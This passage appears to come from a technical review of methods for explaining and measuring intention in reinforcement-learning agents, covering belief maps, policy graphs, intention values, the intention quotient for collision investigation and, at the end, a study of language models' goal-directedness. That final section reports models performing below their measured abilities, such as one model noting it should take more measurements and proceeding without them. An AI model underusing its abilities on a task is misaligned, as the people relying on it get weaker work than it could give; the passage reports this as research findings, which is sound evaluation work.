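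The same referee also pointed out that one could fit a model of the environment to the agent's own training data and simulate in that. For a table-based agent that goes over a fixed set of experience until its estimates settle, this should give much the same result as the belief map, because Q-learning then converges on the values that are correct for the data. Both would show the handicapped player's excess of busts. Simulation and the belief map therefore differ mainly in the data behind their predictions. Simulation in the real environment shows what the agent will bring about, while the belief map shows what its training led it to expect, so the two would disagree for the robot that changed buildings. The map's advantage over a fitted model is greatest while the agent is still learning, because its Q-values then mix fresh experience with stale, and no single model of the environment would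 reproduce them.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) measures how much each piece of information in a state contributes. It similarly separates explaining an agent's outcomes from explaining predictions of those outcomes, because information can affect a prediction without affecting what the agent does.

### Adding time, and making predictions that can fail

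*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups belief maps with other methods that explain an action by its expected outcomes. Some older methods compute the probability of reaching certain kinds of state and insert it into a template sentence. More recent work has mostly addressed two weaknesses of belief maps, their size and their lack of time order. An entry of 0.8 doesn't show whether the agent expects the visit next or much later, which is why the taxi's outward and return journeys overlapped on the map.

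Towers and colleagues recover the order in which the agent expects rewards, but not the states it expects to visit. Their network outputs the expected discounted reward for each of the next N steps, plus one total for all later steps, and these outputs add up to the ordinary Q-value. For the drone going down, the outputs would be 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81, with a coin collected at each step after the first. If each step's reward can only be 0 or 1, dividing a step's output by its discount gives the probability of a reward at that step, an interpretation that fails for the discounted Q-value as a whole.

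Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents in this way to look 40 steps ahead. In the three games compared, the retrained agents scored close to the originals but ran about 10% slower. The Space Invaders agent expected a reward every 8 or 9 steps, which fits how often it can hit something. These experiments were much larger in scale than the belief-map experiments, and Towers and colleagues point out that decompositions by state, including Yau and colleagues', had not been shown to work in complex environments. However, their own method predicts only when a reward will come, not which event will bring it.

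*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, 2025) combines the two ideas. Its method predicts chosen outcomes at each future step up to a fixed horizon, both for the best action and for worse ones. For the parcel robot, it could give the chance of a dead end after one step and of a delivery after two. As with the success table, someone has to choose the outcomes beforehand.

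The NeurIPS referee who asked how anyone could show that a map was wrong also asked why an explanation should list future states rather than future actions. *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (2026) trains a policy to output its next few actions along with its current one, and rewards it both for performing well and for predicting its own actions accurately. Anyone can check the forecast by waiting a few steps, but it gives the user only a short-term plan, not the reason for it.

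*ANTE* (2026) applies the same principle to language-model agents that write code. Before each tool call, the agent writes down what it expects, such as whether a particular test will pass and whether the command will finish without an error. A separate program then compares the forecast with the result. An agent reproducing a bug, for example, should predict that its test will fail. This partly meets the same referee's demand for explanations that someone could check and find wrong. However, one training signal improves the forecasts and another shapes the actions, much as with an actor and a critic. An accurate forecast shows that the agent can predict the result of its action, but not that it acted because of the forecast. Showing that would require a further test, such as altering the forecast and seeing whether the action changes.

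## Policy graphs: estimating intention by watching the agent

An agent has to learn a belief map during training, so the method isn't available to someone who has only a finished agent and cannot look inside it. A policy graph needs only a log of what the agent did. The idea goes back to *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017). Hayes and Shah wanted robots to describe their own policies to human co-workers, and they tested the idea on robots running hand-written rules and on robots trained by reinforcement learning. Their system could answer questions such as "when do you do this?" and "what will you do if that happens?", but the answers never went beyond the next action. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues extended the graph to also estimate how likely the agent is to reach a goal.

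### From a log to a graph

The observer first records many episodes. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues advise keeping everything in raw form, because the observer may later want to describe the states differently.

To simplify the states, the observer next chooses a list of *predicates*, statements that are either true or false of a state, such as "the robot is in the hall" or "the robot is holding a parcel". Recorded states in which the same predicates are true become one state in the graph.

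Then the observer counts. A log of 1,000 episodes of the parcel robot might look like this (a real one would be a little off these round numbers):

| Where the robot is | What it does | What follows | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Goes left | Parcel room | 600 |
| Hall | Goes left | Dead end | 150 |
| Hall | Goes right | Charger | 250 |
| Parcel room | Delivers | Delivery | 540 |
| Parcel room | Leaves | Charger | 60 |

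The counts give estimates of three probabilities. The robot went left in 750 of its 1,000 visits to the hall, so P(left | hall) is 0.75. Of those 750 left turns, 600 reached the parcel room, so P(parcel room | left, hall) is 0.8. The robot had to act 1,600 times in total, 600 of them in the parcel room, so P(parcel room) is 0.375. In the finished graph, each simplified state is a node, and each row of the table is a link labelled with its frequency.

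Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues stress that every number in the graph can be traced to recorded events. A reader can check the 0.8, for example, by looking up the 750 left turns behind it. By contrast, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar predicate-based graph that takes the agent's policy as input and uses a logic solver to work out the links, which requires access to the agent. The drawback of counting is that the graph contains only what the observer saw. If the robot never tried an action in a given state, the graph has no information about what that action would have done.

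### The observer supplies the desire

In this method, a desire is a hypothesis about the agent that the observer writes down and tests. A desire d consists of a set of states, S_d, and an action, a_d, that would fulfil the desire in any of them. If a cleaning robot seems to want to recharge, S_d could be every state in which its battery is low and the charging port is near, and a_d would be docking. For the parcel robot's supposed desire to deliver, S_d is the parcel room and a_d is delivering. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues recognise other kinds of desire, such as keeping a pole upright or staying out of certain states, but develop the method for desires that a single action fulfils.

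Two probabilities from the graph provide a first check on whether the agent has the hypothesised desire. The robot is in a position to fulfil the desire with probability P(S_d) = 0.375, and when it is, it takes the opportunity with probability P(a_d | S_d) = 0.9. If the second probability were 0, the observer would have good reason to drop the hypothesis.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues deliberately leave it to a person to propose the agent's desires. They argue that a program searching the statistics for desires could pick up spurious patterns, and that even if it found something real, people would still have to work out why the agent should want it. A person already understands the desires they propose.

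The drawback is that the method can only test goals somebody has thought of. The parcel robot ends 31% of its episodes at the charger, but an observer who never considers charging will see those episodes only as failed deliveries. The calculation also works for implausible goals, so whether a goal counts as a "desire" depends entirely on the observer's judgement. If the observer named the dead end as the goal, the hall would get a value of 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, and nothing in the graph would show that this goal is stranger than delivery.

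### The intention value

The two figures above cover only states where the agent can fulfil the desire at once, and in most tasks it spends little time there. The intention value extends the calculation to every other state. It is the probability that the agent, starting in state s, will at some point fulfil the desire:

I_d(s) = Σ P(path) · P(a_d | last state of the path), summed over all paths from s to a state in S_d that do not fulfil the desire on the way

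The probability of a path is the product of P(a | s) · P(s′ | a, s) over its steps. A path with no steps has probability 1, so the parcel room has an intention value of 0.9. Only one path leads from the hall to the parcel room, so the hall's value is 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.54. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues introduce a commitment threshold, set separately, as the lowest value at which an observer should speak of an intention.

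When the agent can go round in circles, the number of paths is infinite, and it is easier to write the same quantity as a set of linear equations with one equation per state. This works because fixing the policy removes all choice from a Markov decision process and leaves a *Markov chain*, in which each state simply leads to others with known probabilities, as *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) sets out. For a state outside S_d,

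I_d(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · I_d(s′), summed over the next states s′

and for a state inside S_d,

I_d(s) = P(a_d | s) + Σ P(a, s′ | s) · I_d(s′), summed over the next states s′ and the actions a other than a_d

The dead end and the charger end the episode without a delivery, so their values are 0. The parcel room's value is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and the hall's is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.54. If some states form a closed loop that never reaches the goal, the equations have more than one solution, because they only require those states to have equal values. The correct solution is the smallest non-negative one, which gives such states 0.

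This is a standard calculation, and others have used it for similar purposes. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) also models an intention as the agent reaching a goal in a Markov decision process, with no time limit, but it starts from a known model and policy, whereas Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues start from counts.

The hall's 0.54 is how often the robot actually delivers from there, and it matches the undiscounted value estimate from earlier. It is lower than Q-learning's 0.8 for going left, which is how often the robot could deliver in this building, because the robot sometimes goes right or leaves the parcel room empty-handed. An observer can work out both numbers from the log, but 0.54 predicts the robot's behavior better.

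### Working backwards, and where to stop

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use an algorithm that works backwards from the goal rather than solving the equations directly. It gives the parcel room its 0.9, looks up every state that leads there, and gives each one 0.9 times the probability of that transition. The hall leads to the parcel room with probability 0.6, so it receives 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The algorithm would then use the 0.54 in the same way for any states that lead to the hall, and so on.

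The algorithm never passes a share back through a transition in which the agent fulfils the desire. Suppose the robot went back to the hall after each delivery to fetch another parcel. Its chance of making at least one delivery would still be 0.54. But if the algorithm passed shares back through the delivery, the hall would also get credit for the second delivery, the third and so on, and its total would be 0.54 / (1 − 0.54) = 1.17. That is the average number of deliveries before the robot ends up at the charger or in the dead end, not a probability. The algorithm still passes shares back through the other transitions out of the parcel room, since a robot that leaves without a parcel might come back and deliver later.

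The algorithm also needs a stopping rule, because shares could go round a loop for ever. It drops any share below a cut-off, which Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues usually set at 0.0001. For a simple loop, this barely changes the result. If leaving the parcel room took the robot back to the hall, the hall would receive 0.54 for delivering on the first visit, 0.0324 for the second, 0.0019 for the third and 0.0001 for the fourth, and the algorithm would discard the rest. The equations give 0.5745, and the discarded shares add up to less than 0.00001.

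With many branching routes, the error can reach 1, the largest possible error in a probability. The algorithm follows each route separately and drops every route that is improbable on its own, however many there are. For example, a robot might pass 14 junctions on its way to a delivery that it always makes. At each junction it picks one of two lanes at random, and both lead to the next junction. Its intention value should be 1 everywhere. But there are 16,384 routes from the first junction, each with a probability of about 0.00006, and the algorithm discards them all. It therefore gives the first junction a value of 0 and the second a value of 1. Solving the equations avoids this error, as does adding up all the contributions that reach a state before passing any of them back.

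In tasks that repeat, the cut-off also acts as a time limit. The definition of the intention value has no such limit, so an agent that will keep delivering every now and then indefinitely has a value of 1 in almost every state. That would make the measure useless for telling what the agent currently intends, but the cut-off hides the problem. If the next state is as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely ones, a path's probability falls below 0.0001 after seven steps. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested their method on Overcooked, a video game in which two agents repeatedly cook and deliver soup, and they report many values well below 1, probably in part because of the cut-off. Some time limit would fit their description of intentions as desires that they expect the agent to fulfil "soon". But this one is shorter for erratic agents than for predictable ones, and it wasn't chosen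 to serve as a time limit. It would be cleaner to compute the probability of fulfilment within a stated number of steps.

### Too few predicates, or too many

All of these numbers depend on how the observer describes the states. With too few predicates, the graph merges situations that the agent treats differently. If the observer of the parcel robot recorded only whether it was indoors, the hall and the parcel room would become a single state, and the observer could not express the desire to deliver in the graph.

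Too many predicates cause the opposite problem. Twenty predicates allow about a million combinations, so the observer will see most states rarely or never. The richest description that Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried in Overcooked includes what each agent is holding, how far along the soup is, which move would bring the agent nearer to each useful item, and where its partner stands. This gives about 6.2 million combinations for a kitchen with one pot. Most of them cannot occur, but the log contained at most 600,000 steps (1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps each). If the observer has seen a state only once, and the agent happened to deliver, the estimate of P(deliver | s) will be 1, which is unreliable. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between two states by the number of predicates on which they differ, so that the estimate for a rare state can use data from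 similar states, with some loss of reliability.

A program can choose the predicates instead, for example by fitting a decision tree that separates states in which the agent acts differently, but the resulting categories may mean little to the person who wants an explanation. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of "sugar high" and "sugar low" with an arbitrary threshold between them. They also concede that a task with camera images is hard to describe in predicates, and that describing a game like chess this way would lose essential information. *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* (Gimenez-Abalos, 2024) calls the need to simplify states one of the main drawbacks of the approach.

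### Entropy and the traffic light

To compare descriptions before anyone has proposed a desire, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. They split the uncertainty about what happens next into two parts:

Action entropy: H_a(s) = −Σ P(a | s) · log₂ P(a | s), summed over the actions a

World entropy: H_w(s) = −Σ P(a | s) · Σ P(s′ | a, s) · log₂ P(s′ | a, s), summed over the actions a and the next states s′

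Action entropy is the uncertainty about what the agent will do, and world entropy is the uncertainty that remains about the result once the action is known. For the parcel robot, the action entropy is 0.81 bits in the hall and 0.47 bits in the parcel room. The world entropy is 0 in the parcel room, where each action has only one result, and in the hall it comes entirely from the dead end. To score a whole graph, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues average the entropies over the states, weighting each state by P(s), and a lower score is supposed to be better.

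Adding predicates tends to move the two parts in opposite directions, because the agent's actions become easier to predict but there are more distinct next states. Action entropy also makes overly detailed descriptions look better than they are, since a state seen only once has an action entropy of exactly 0.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use an invented example to show a worse flaw. An agent faces a traffic light and can go up, down, left or right. Going up on green earns a reward, going up on red earns a penalty, and nothing else affects the reward. The light is yellow 50% of the time, red 45% and green 5%, whatever the agent does. The agent follows an optimal policy. It always goes up on green, always goes left on yellow, and picks at random between left, down and right on red.

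One single-predicate description records only whether the light is green, so it merges yellow with red. Another records only whether the light is red, so it merges yellow with green. The first keeps the only distinction that affects the reward. A copy of the agent that sampled its actions from the first graph would still go up on every green light and never on red. A copy that used the second graph would go up on only 9% of green lights, because green makes up one eleventh of the merged yellow-green state.

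Action entropy nevertheless favours the second description. The paper reports 0.89 bits for the first and 0.71 for the second. The frequencies above, which it offers only as an illustration, give about 1.15 and 0.95, so the ranking is the same. Merging yellow with red mixes a predictable habit with random behaviour in a state that covers 95% of the time, which raises the average entropy. Merging yellow with green obscures the decision that matters, but green is so rare that this barely affects the average.

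Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say that measures based on desires would score the better description higher. The simple check does this, provided the observer restates the desire as "go up when the light may be green". The agent then takes its opportunity 100% of the time in the first graph and 9% in the second. The full intention value doesn't distinguish the two graphs. With no time limit, it is 1 in every state of both, because the agent will eventually go up in the right state.

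The same thing happened with a trained agent. In one Overcooked kitchen, a counter separates the two agents, and one has to wait for the other to pass onions and dishes across. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built four graphs of the waiting agent, which had trained with an imitation of a human player, and then replaced it with a copy based on each graph in turn. The last column gives the change from the pair's average score with the original agent, which was 107.99.

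| Description of the state | Action entropy | World entropy | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.70 | 0.48 | −107.99 |
| Adds what the partner is holding | 1.57 | 0.68 | −107.99 |
| Adds where the partner is | 1.65 | 0.79 | +0.61 |
| Adds both | 1.49 | 0.91 | +8.61 |

The copies matched the original when the description included the partner's position and scored zero when it didn't. Yet an observer who could add only one of the two facts, and chose using either action entropy or total entropy, would have picked the wrong one. This result comes from a single agent in a single kitchen, but a fall from 108 to 0 is too large to be noise. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also note that their intention-based scores hardly differed between the four descriptions in this kitchen, so those scores would not have revealed the fault either.

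Running a copy is therefore the most informative of these tests. A large drop in score is clear evidence that the graph is missing something. Equal scores are less conclusive, because two agents can earn the same score in different ways, so Gimenez-Abalos goes slightly too far in arguing that they show the graph must have captured the behaviour critical to the task. The preprint itself warns that a copy that outscores the original may have captured a different policy. The test also requires access to the environment, which an outside observer may not have.

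### When the agent remembers

Multiplying probabilities along a path is valid only under the Markov assumption, which Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues apply to both the agent's choices and the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) defines a policy as Markovian if any two histories that end in the same state lead to the same probabilities for the next action.

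For a policy graph, "state" means the simplified state, which makes the assumption much harder to satisfy. Suppose a front hall and a back hall both open onto one corridor. A robot always goes on to deliver parcels if it enters through the front hall, and to charge if it enters through the back. If half of the episodes start in each hall, the graph will give the robot a 0.5 probability of turning towards the parcels when it is in the corridor. Both halls will then get an intention value of 0.5 for delivering, although the true values are 1 for the front hall and 0 for the back.

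An observer can catch this kind of error by counting how many of the logged episodes that passed through a state later fulfilled the desire. This count needs no Markov assumption, so if it differs from the intention value, the predicates leave out some part of the history that matters. Here, adding a predicate for the hall where the robot started fixes the error. Unlike plain counting, the graph combines pieces of different episodes, which helps when few episodes pass through the state, and it shows the routes to the goal as well as the probability of reaching it.

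The problem is harder to fix when the missing fact is inside the agent. For Bratman, and for Cohen and Levesque, intending something means having settled on it and sticking with it. An agent that does so keeps its decision in memory, so its next action depends on more than an observer can see. Suppose that a robot standing in a hall has already settled on delivering in some episodes and on charging in others. The graph would average the two and give an intermediate value, which would suggest that the robot was only weakly committed even though it had made up its mind in every episode.

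## Separating what the agent tries to do from what the world allows

An intention value can change even when the agent doesn't. Suppose the parcel robot moves to a building where going left reaches the parcel room with probability 0.2 instead of 0.8. Its policy stays the same, but its intention value in the hall falls from 0.54 to 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.135. With a commitment threshold of 0.5, an observer would say the robot intended to deliver in the first building but not in the second.

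Montese traces the problem to how the intention value is defined: it multiplies the probability of the agent's choice, P(a | s), by the probability of the environment's response, P(s′ | a, s). A high value may therefore mean that the agent is trying to reach the goal, that the goal is easy to reach, or both. If both directions led to the parcel room, a robot that turned at random in the hall would still score 0.9 there. The obvious fix is to compare what the agent achieves with what it could have achieved.

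### The intention quotient and the scope of agency

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, wanted to help investigators tell deliberate harm by a machine from negligent design and from accidents. Their method needs a Markov decision process, the agent's policy and a set of states that represent the outcome, such as a collision. For each state s, a program called a probabilistic model checker computes three probabilities of reaching the outcome: P_agent(s) under the agent's own policy, P_max(s) under the allowed policy most likely to reach it, and P_min(s) under the one least likely to. Two measures follow:

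Intention quotient: ρ(s) = [P_agent(s) − P_min(s)] / [P_max(s) − P_min(s)]

Scope of agency: σ(s) = P_max(s) − P_min(s)

In the hall, the best policy for delivering always goes left and always delivers, which succeeds with probability 0.8. The worst policy goes right and never delivers. The robot's quotient is therefore 0.54 / 0.8 = 0.675, with a scope of 0.8. In the harder building, the scope falls to 0.2, but the quotient is still 0.135 / 0.2 = 0.675.

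P_min matters because some outcomes are likely whatever the agent does. Suppose a car is sliding on ice and will hit a wall with probability 0.85. The most careful driving would lower this to 0.8, and deliberately aiming for the wall would raise it to 0.9. An intention value of 0.85 would suggest that the driver meant to hit the wall, but the quotient is 0.5 and the scope only 0.1.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues would require a quotient of exactly 1 from an agent with perfect knowledge. They relax this requirement because real agents have imprecise sensors, limited computing power and faulty models of other road users. *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, adds that an agent may fall short of the best policy because its training stopped early or because it was balancing several goals.

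### From one state to a course of events

An investigator usually has a record of everything that led up to an outcome. For a record of n states, the scope is the plain average of the scopes, and the quotient is an average weighted by scope, so that moments when the agent could change a lot count for more:

σ(record) = (1/n) · Σ σ(s)

ρ(record) = Σ σ(s) · ρ(s) / Σ σ(s) = Σ [P_agent(s) − P_min(s)] / Σ [P_max(s) − P_min(s)]

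The last form follows because each σ(s) cancels the denominator of ρ(s). It also handles states where the scope is zero. Such a state has an undefined quotient (0/0), but it adds nothing to either sum. The quotient for the whole record is undefined only if the scope is zero in every state.

Suppose the parcel robot goes from the hall to the parcel room and delivers. The record has three states, and the scope is 0 in the last one because the delivery has already happened. The quotient is (0.54 + 0.9) / (0.8 + 1) = 0.8, and the average scope is 1.8 / 3 = 0.6.

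In their experiments, Cano Córdoba and colleagues turn these numbers into one of three verdicts:

- The agent shows evidence of intentional behaviour if the scope is at least 0.5 and the quotient at least 0.75.
- It shows evidence of non-intentional behaviour if the scope is at least 0.5 and the quotient at most 0.25.
- In all other cases there is not enough evidence.

The robot's run gets the first verdict. The same run in the harder building has a quotient of 1.035 / 1.2 = 0.86 but a scope of only 0.4, so there is not enough evidence. The quotient is higher even though the policy is the same, because the hall, where the robot is less consistent, has less weight in the average. Averaging over a record therefore brings back some of the world's influence on the quotient.

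The average scope also depends on how long the agent spends in situations it can't affect. If a driver aims at someone, hits a patch of ice and slides for a long time before the collision, every second of sliding lowers the average. The average could fall below 0.5 even if the driver was fully in control before hitting the ice.

*Towards Responsible AI* calls the three thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices". It suggests having everyone involved agree on them beforehand and adapting them to the standard of proof, which is stricter in a criminal trial than in a civil one.

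### The car and the pedestrian

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried the method on a simulated collision. A car drives along a slippery road towards a crosswalk, a parked truck blocks its view, and it hits a pedestrian who steps out. The car can brake, accelerate or coast, and its top speed is 5 metres per second. On the slippery stretch, braking and accelerating sometimes have no effect. The pedestrian moves at random but prefers the crosswalk and tries to avoid the car. The model has about 120,000 states. For comparison, they allow only policies that do not stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

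(Their published formula for a collision is puzzling. It covers any state in which car and pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other along the road *or* across it. Taken literally, that would include a pedestrian standing 50 metres ahead in the car's lane, so they presumably meant "and".)

For the original collision, the car had a quotient of 0.73 and a scope of 0.18. It behaved almost like a car trying to hit the pedestrian, but on that road a careful car would have been nearly as likely to hit them. The result was therefore "not enough evidence".

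In such cases the method looks at *counterfactual scenarios*, variations on what happened. An expert can propose them, for example by asking what would have happened if the road had been dry. A program can also generate them by holding the movements of the car and the pedestrian fixed and varying the surroundings within set ranges. It accepts a variation only if the sequence of events is still possible and still ends in a collision. A third way is to pick sequences whose states are all close to the original ones by some measure of distance, but such distances take a lot of computation and are hard to explain to a user.

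For the collision, Cano Córdoba and colleagues varied where the slippery stretch began and ended, how slippery it was, how readily the pedestrian stepped in front of cars, and whether the truck was there. They added scenarios in batches of five and repeated the procedure five times. The table gives the averages.

| Scenarios, including the original | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|
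| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With 21 scenarios, both numbers reached their thresholds, which counted as evidence of intentional behaviour. This verdict is about the car's policy in general. The car's choices hardly mattered in the conditions of the actual collision. The scope was highest with a dry road and a clear view, so the evidence comes mostly from what the car would have done in those better conditions.

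They then put two other drivers through the same scenario. The thesis explains how it designed all three.

| Driver | Scenarios used | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives to the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
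| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Non-intentional |

The ranking matches the design, which is encouraging, but it comes from three hand-written drivers in one hand-written scenario. *Towards Responsible AI* says that proper validation would require asking people how intentional the drivers' behaviour looks, and leaves that for later.

The stopping rule is also a weakness. The procedure adds scenarios until it can give a verdict, and two of the three drivers got theirs with a scope of 0.50 or 0.52, barely enough. If the true average over all the variations were slightly below 0.5, a batch of scenarios could still, by chance, raise the running average above the threshold and end the search. Fixing the number of scenarios in advance would prevent this.

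### Recklessness, comparisons and missing beliefs

The driver who ignored the pedestrian scored 0.53, which fits the thesis's suggestion that negligence and recklessness produce middling quotients, but the same driving can score much higher or lower on other roads. On a very narrow street, a driver who ignores pedestrians might hit one with probability 0.9, compared with 0.95 for a driver who aims at them and 0.05 for a careful driver. The reckless driver's quotient would be 0.85 / 0.9 = 0.94, well into the range for intentional behaviour. On a wide, quiet street, the same driver might hit someone with probability 0.05, compared with 0.8 for aiming and 0 for driving carefully, which gives a quotient of 0.06.

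The thesis suggests a better way to tell the two apart. A driver who wants to hit the pedestrian will adjust to where the pedestrian is, for example by waiting until they are vulnerable, whereas a reckless driver won't. An investigator could test for this by moving the pedestrian in the simulation and checking whether the car's actions change.

The quotient also depends on which policies the investigator allows for comparison. Suppose someone argues that no sensible delivery robot would go left less than half the time, or leave the parcel room empty-handed more than one time in ten. The parcel robot meets both conditions, but the worst allowed policy now delivers with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the robot's quotient in the hall drops from 0.675 to (0.54 − 0.36) / (0.8 − 0.36) = 0.41. The choice of policies matters more when the outcome is harmful. If the comparison with the car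 had included policies that park at the start of the street, P_min would have been lower, and every driver would have seemed more intent on hitting the pedestrian. Restricting the comparison to cars that keep moving is reasonable, but a manufacturer and a victim's lawyer would probably disagree about exactly which policies to allow.

The original method covers only reaching a set of states. The thesis lets the investigator describe that set with a formula that joins simple properties with "and", "or" and "not", such as "the parcel has arrived and the battery is not empty". Conditions about order, such as charging before delivering, would need a state description that records what has already happened. The thesis also covers outcomes the agent tries to avoid, and proves that the scope stays the same while the quotient becomes 1 − ρ. The cautious driver's 0.14 for hitting the pedestrian is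 therefore equivalent to 0.86 for avoiding them. This makes "non-intentional" a misleading name for the second verdict, because a driver receives it for avoiding the outcome, not merely for being indifferent to it.

Another definition, inspired by Cohen and Levesque, counts an agent as committed to an outcome if, from some step of the record onwards, its quotient stays above a threshold whenever the outcome is possible but not yet certain. As written, this is too easy to satisfy, because "some step" can be the last one. If the record ends in a collision, the outcome is certain at that step, so the condition holds automatically and every driver counts as committed to the collision. The definition needs to require commitment to begin while the agent still has something to decide.

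The most serious limitation, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues concede, is that the method has no access to what the agent believes. Someone who intends an outcome must believe that their actions will help bring it about, so the researchers claim only "incomplete evidence" of intentional behaviour. The thesis gives the example of a car that misreads speed-limit signs, taking 30 for 80. The car would show evidence of intending to speed, but only in slow zones, even though it is trying to keep to the limit. The thesis argues that for other road users this car is equivalent to one that speeds on purpose. That may justify holding the manufacturer responsible, but it doesn't make it correct to say that the car intends to speed.

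Mistaken beliefs can also hide an intention. The parcel robot's quotient stayed at 0.675 in the harder building only because the robot had a single route to a delivery. Suppose that going right also reaches the parcel room, with probability 0.6. The robot's quotient in the hall is then 0.675 / 0.8 = 0.84 in the original building. In the harder one, going right is the better choice, but a robot that has stopped learning still prefers left, so its quotient falls to 0.27 / 0.6 = 0.45. It may be trying just as hard as before, but with outdated information.

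The comparison policies have an advantage over the agent because they can use everything in the state. In the pedestrian study, the state includes the pedestrian's position, apparently even when the truck hides them from the car. P_min may then describe a driver who brakes for someone it can't see, which would make the real car's scope look larger than it was. Definitions of intent that refer to the agent's own beliefs address this problem, but they require finding out what those beliefs are.

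### Potential intention: the same repair for policy graphs

To compute the quotient, an investigator needs a correct model of the environment and a policy they can evaluate in every relevant state. Someone with only a log of behaviour has neither, but can build a policy graph and correct its intention values in a similar way. Montese proposes *potential intention*, the highest intention value the agent could attain if it chose every action for the sake of one desire. For the parcel robot in the hall, potential intention is 0.8 in the original building and 0.2 in the harder one, and dividing the robot's intention value by its potential intention gives 0.675 in both. This work is still in progress and has no published results. Montese hopes to use potential intention to spot actions that serve a desire poorly and to work out which of several desires an agent puts first.

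Potential intention has no counterpart to P_min, but this rarely matters. In a policy graph, an agent must take an action, such as delivering, to fulfill a desire, and it can usually avoid taking that action. The lowest achievable value is then 0, so the ratio of intention to potential intention equals the quotient.

Actions missing from the log cause a harder problem. If the robot had never gone left, its potential intention would be 0. Rare actions cause the opposite error. Suppose the robot tried a side door once and happened to end up in the parcel room. The graph would record that door as working every time, potential intention in the hall would jump to 1, and the robot would seem to be neglecting a perfect route. The same bias makes Q-learning overestimate values. An observer should therefore leave out actions with few recorded attempts, or at least report the result with and without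 them.

### Language models that could do better

An agent may fall short of the best policy because it isn't trying or because it isn't able, and neither the quotient nor potential intention distinguishes these cases. Suppose the parcel robot leaves the parcel room empty-handed only because its gripper slips one time in ten. Then the most it could achieve is 0.72, and dividing its 0.54 by that would give 0.75 instead of 0.675.

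Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, built their measure around this distinction. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and compute it as

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

R_actual is the model's average score on a task, R_random is the average score from choosing actions at random, and R_able is what the model would score if it made full use of its abilities. A result of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, even if its score is low. A negative result means it does worse than chance, and a result above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities.

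The tasks take place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The model often has to measure the blocks, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. It can measure any number of times.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a height |
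| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and selecting arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and also build the towers, with 20% of actions going wrong at random and occasional distracting text | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All of the above |

To find R_able for the first task, Everitt and colleagues asked the model only to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder who makes errors of that size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. The average over 10,000 simulated towers is R_able.

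With five blocks, a random two-block tower averages 15 cm and the best possible one averages 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough to build towers averaging 17 cm, but its towers average 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model with perfect measuring skills and the same towers would score only 0.4, because it could have averaged 17.5 cm.

They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all since superseded, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the two tasks that involved measuring was too small to be certain. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, which was the clearest sign that the models were not using their full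 ability. In one run with five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. One measurement of a 9 cm block is typically off by about 0.9 cm, roughly the average gap between one block and the next tallest, so the model was partly guessing when it chose blocks.

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement but no better than the other models at the full plan-and-execute task, which lowered their goal-directedness scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar in a separate test of whether a model would rebuild a tower that kept falling down, except that the Gemini models did not fit the pattern.

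Longer tasks also mean longer transcripts, which can confuse a language model. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than on the undivided task, so length alone doesn't explain the gap. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but it still fell well short of what it could do. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made the towers worse.

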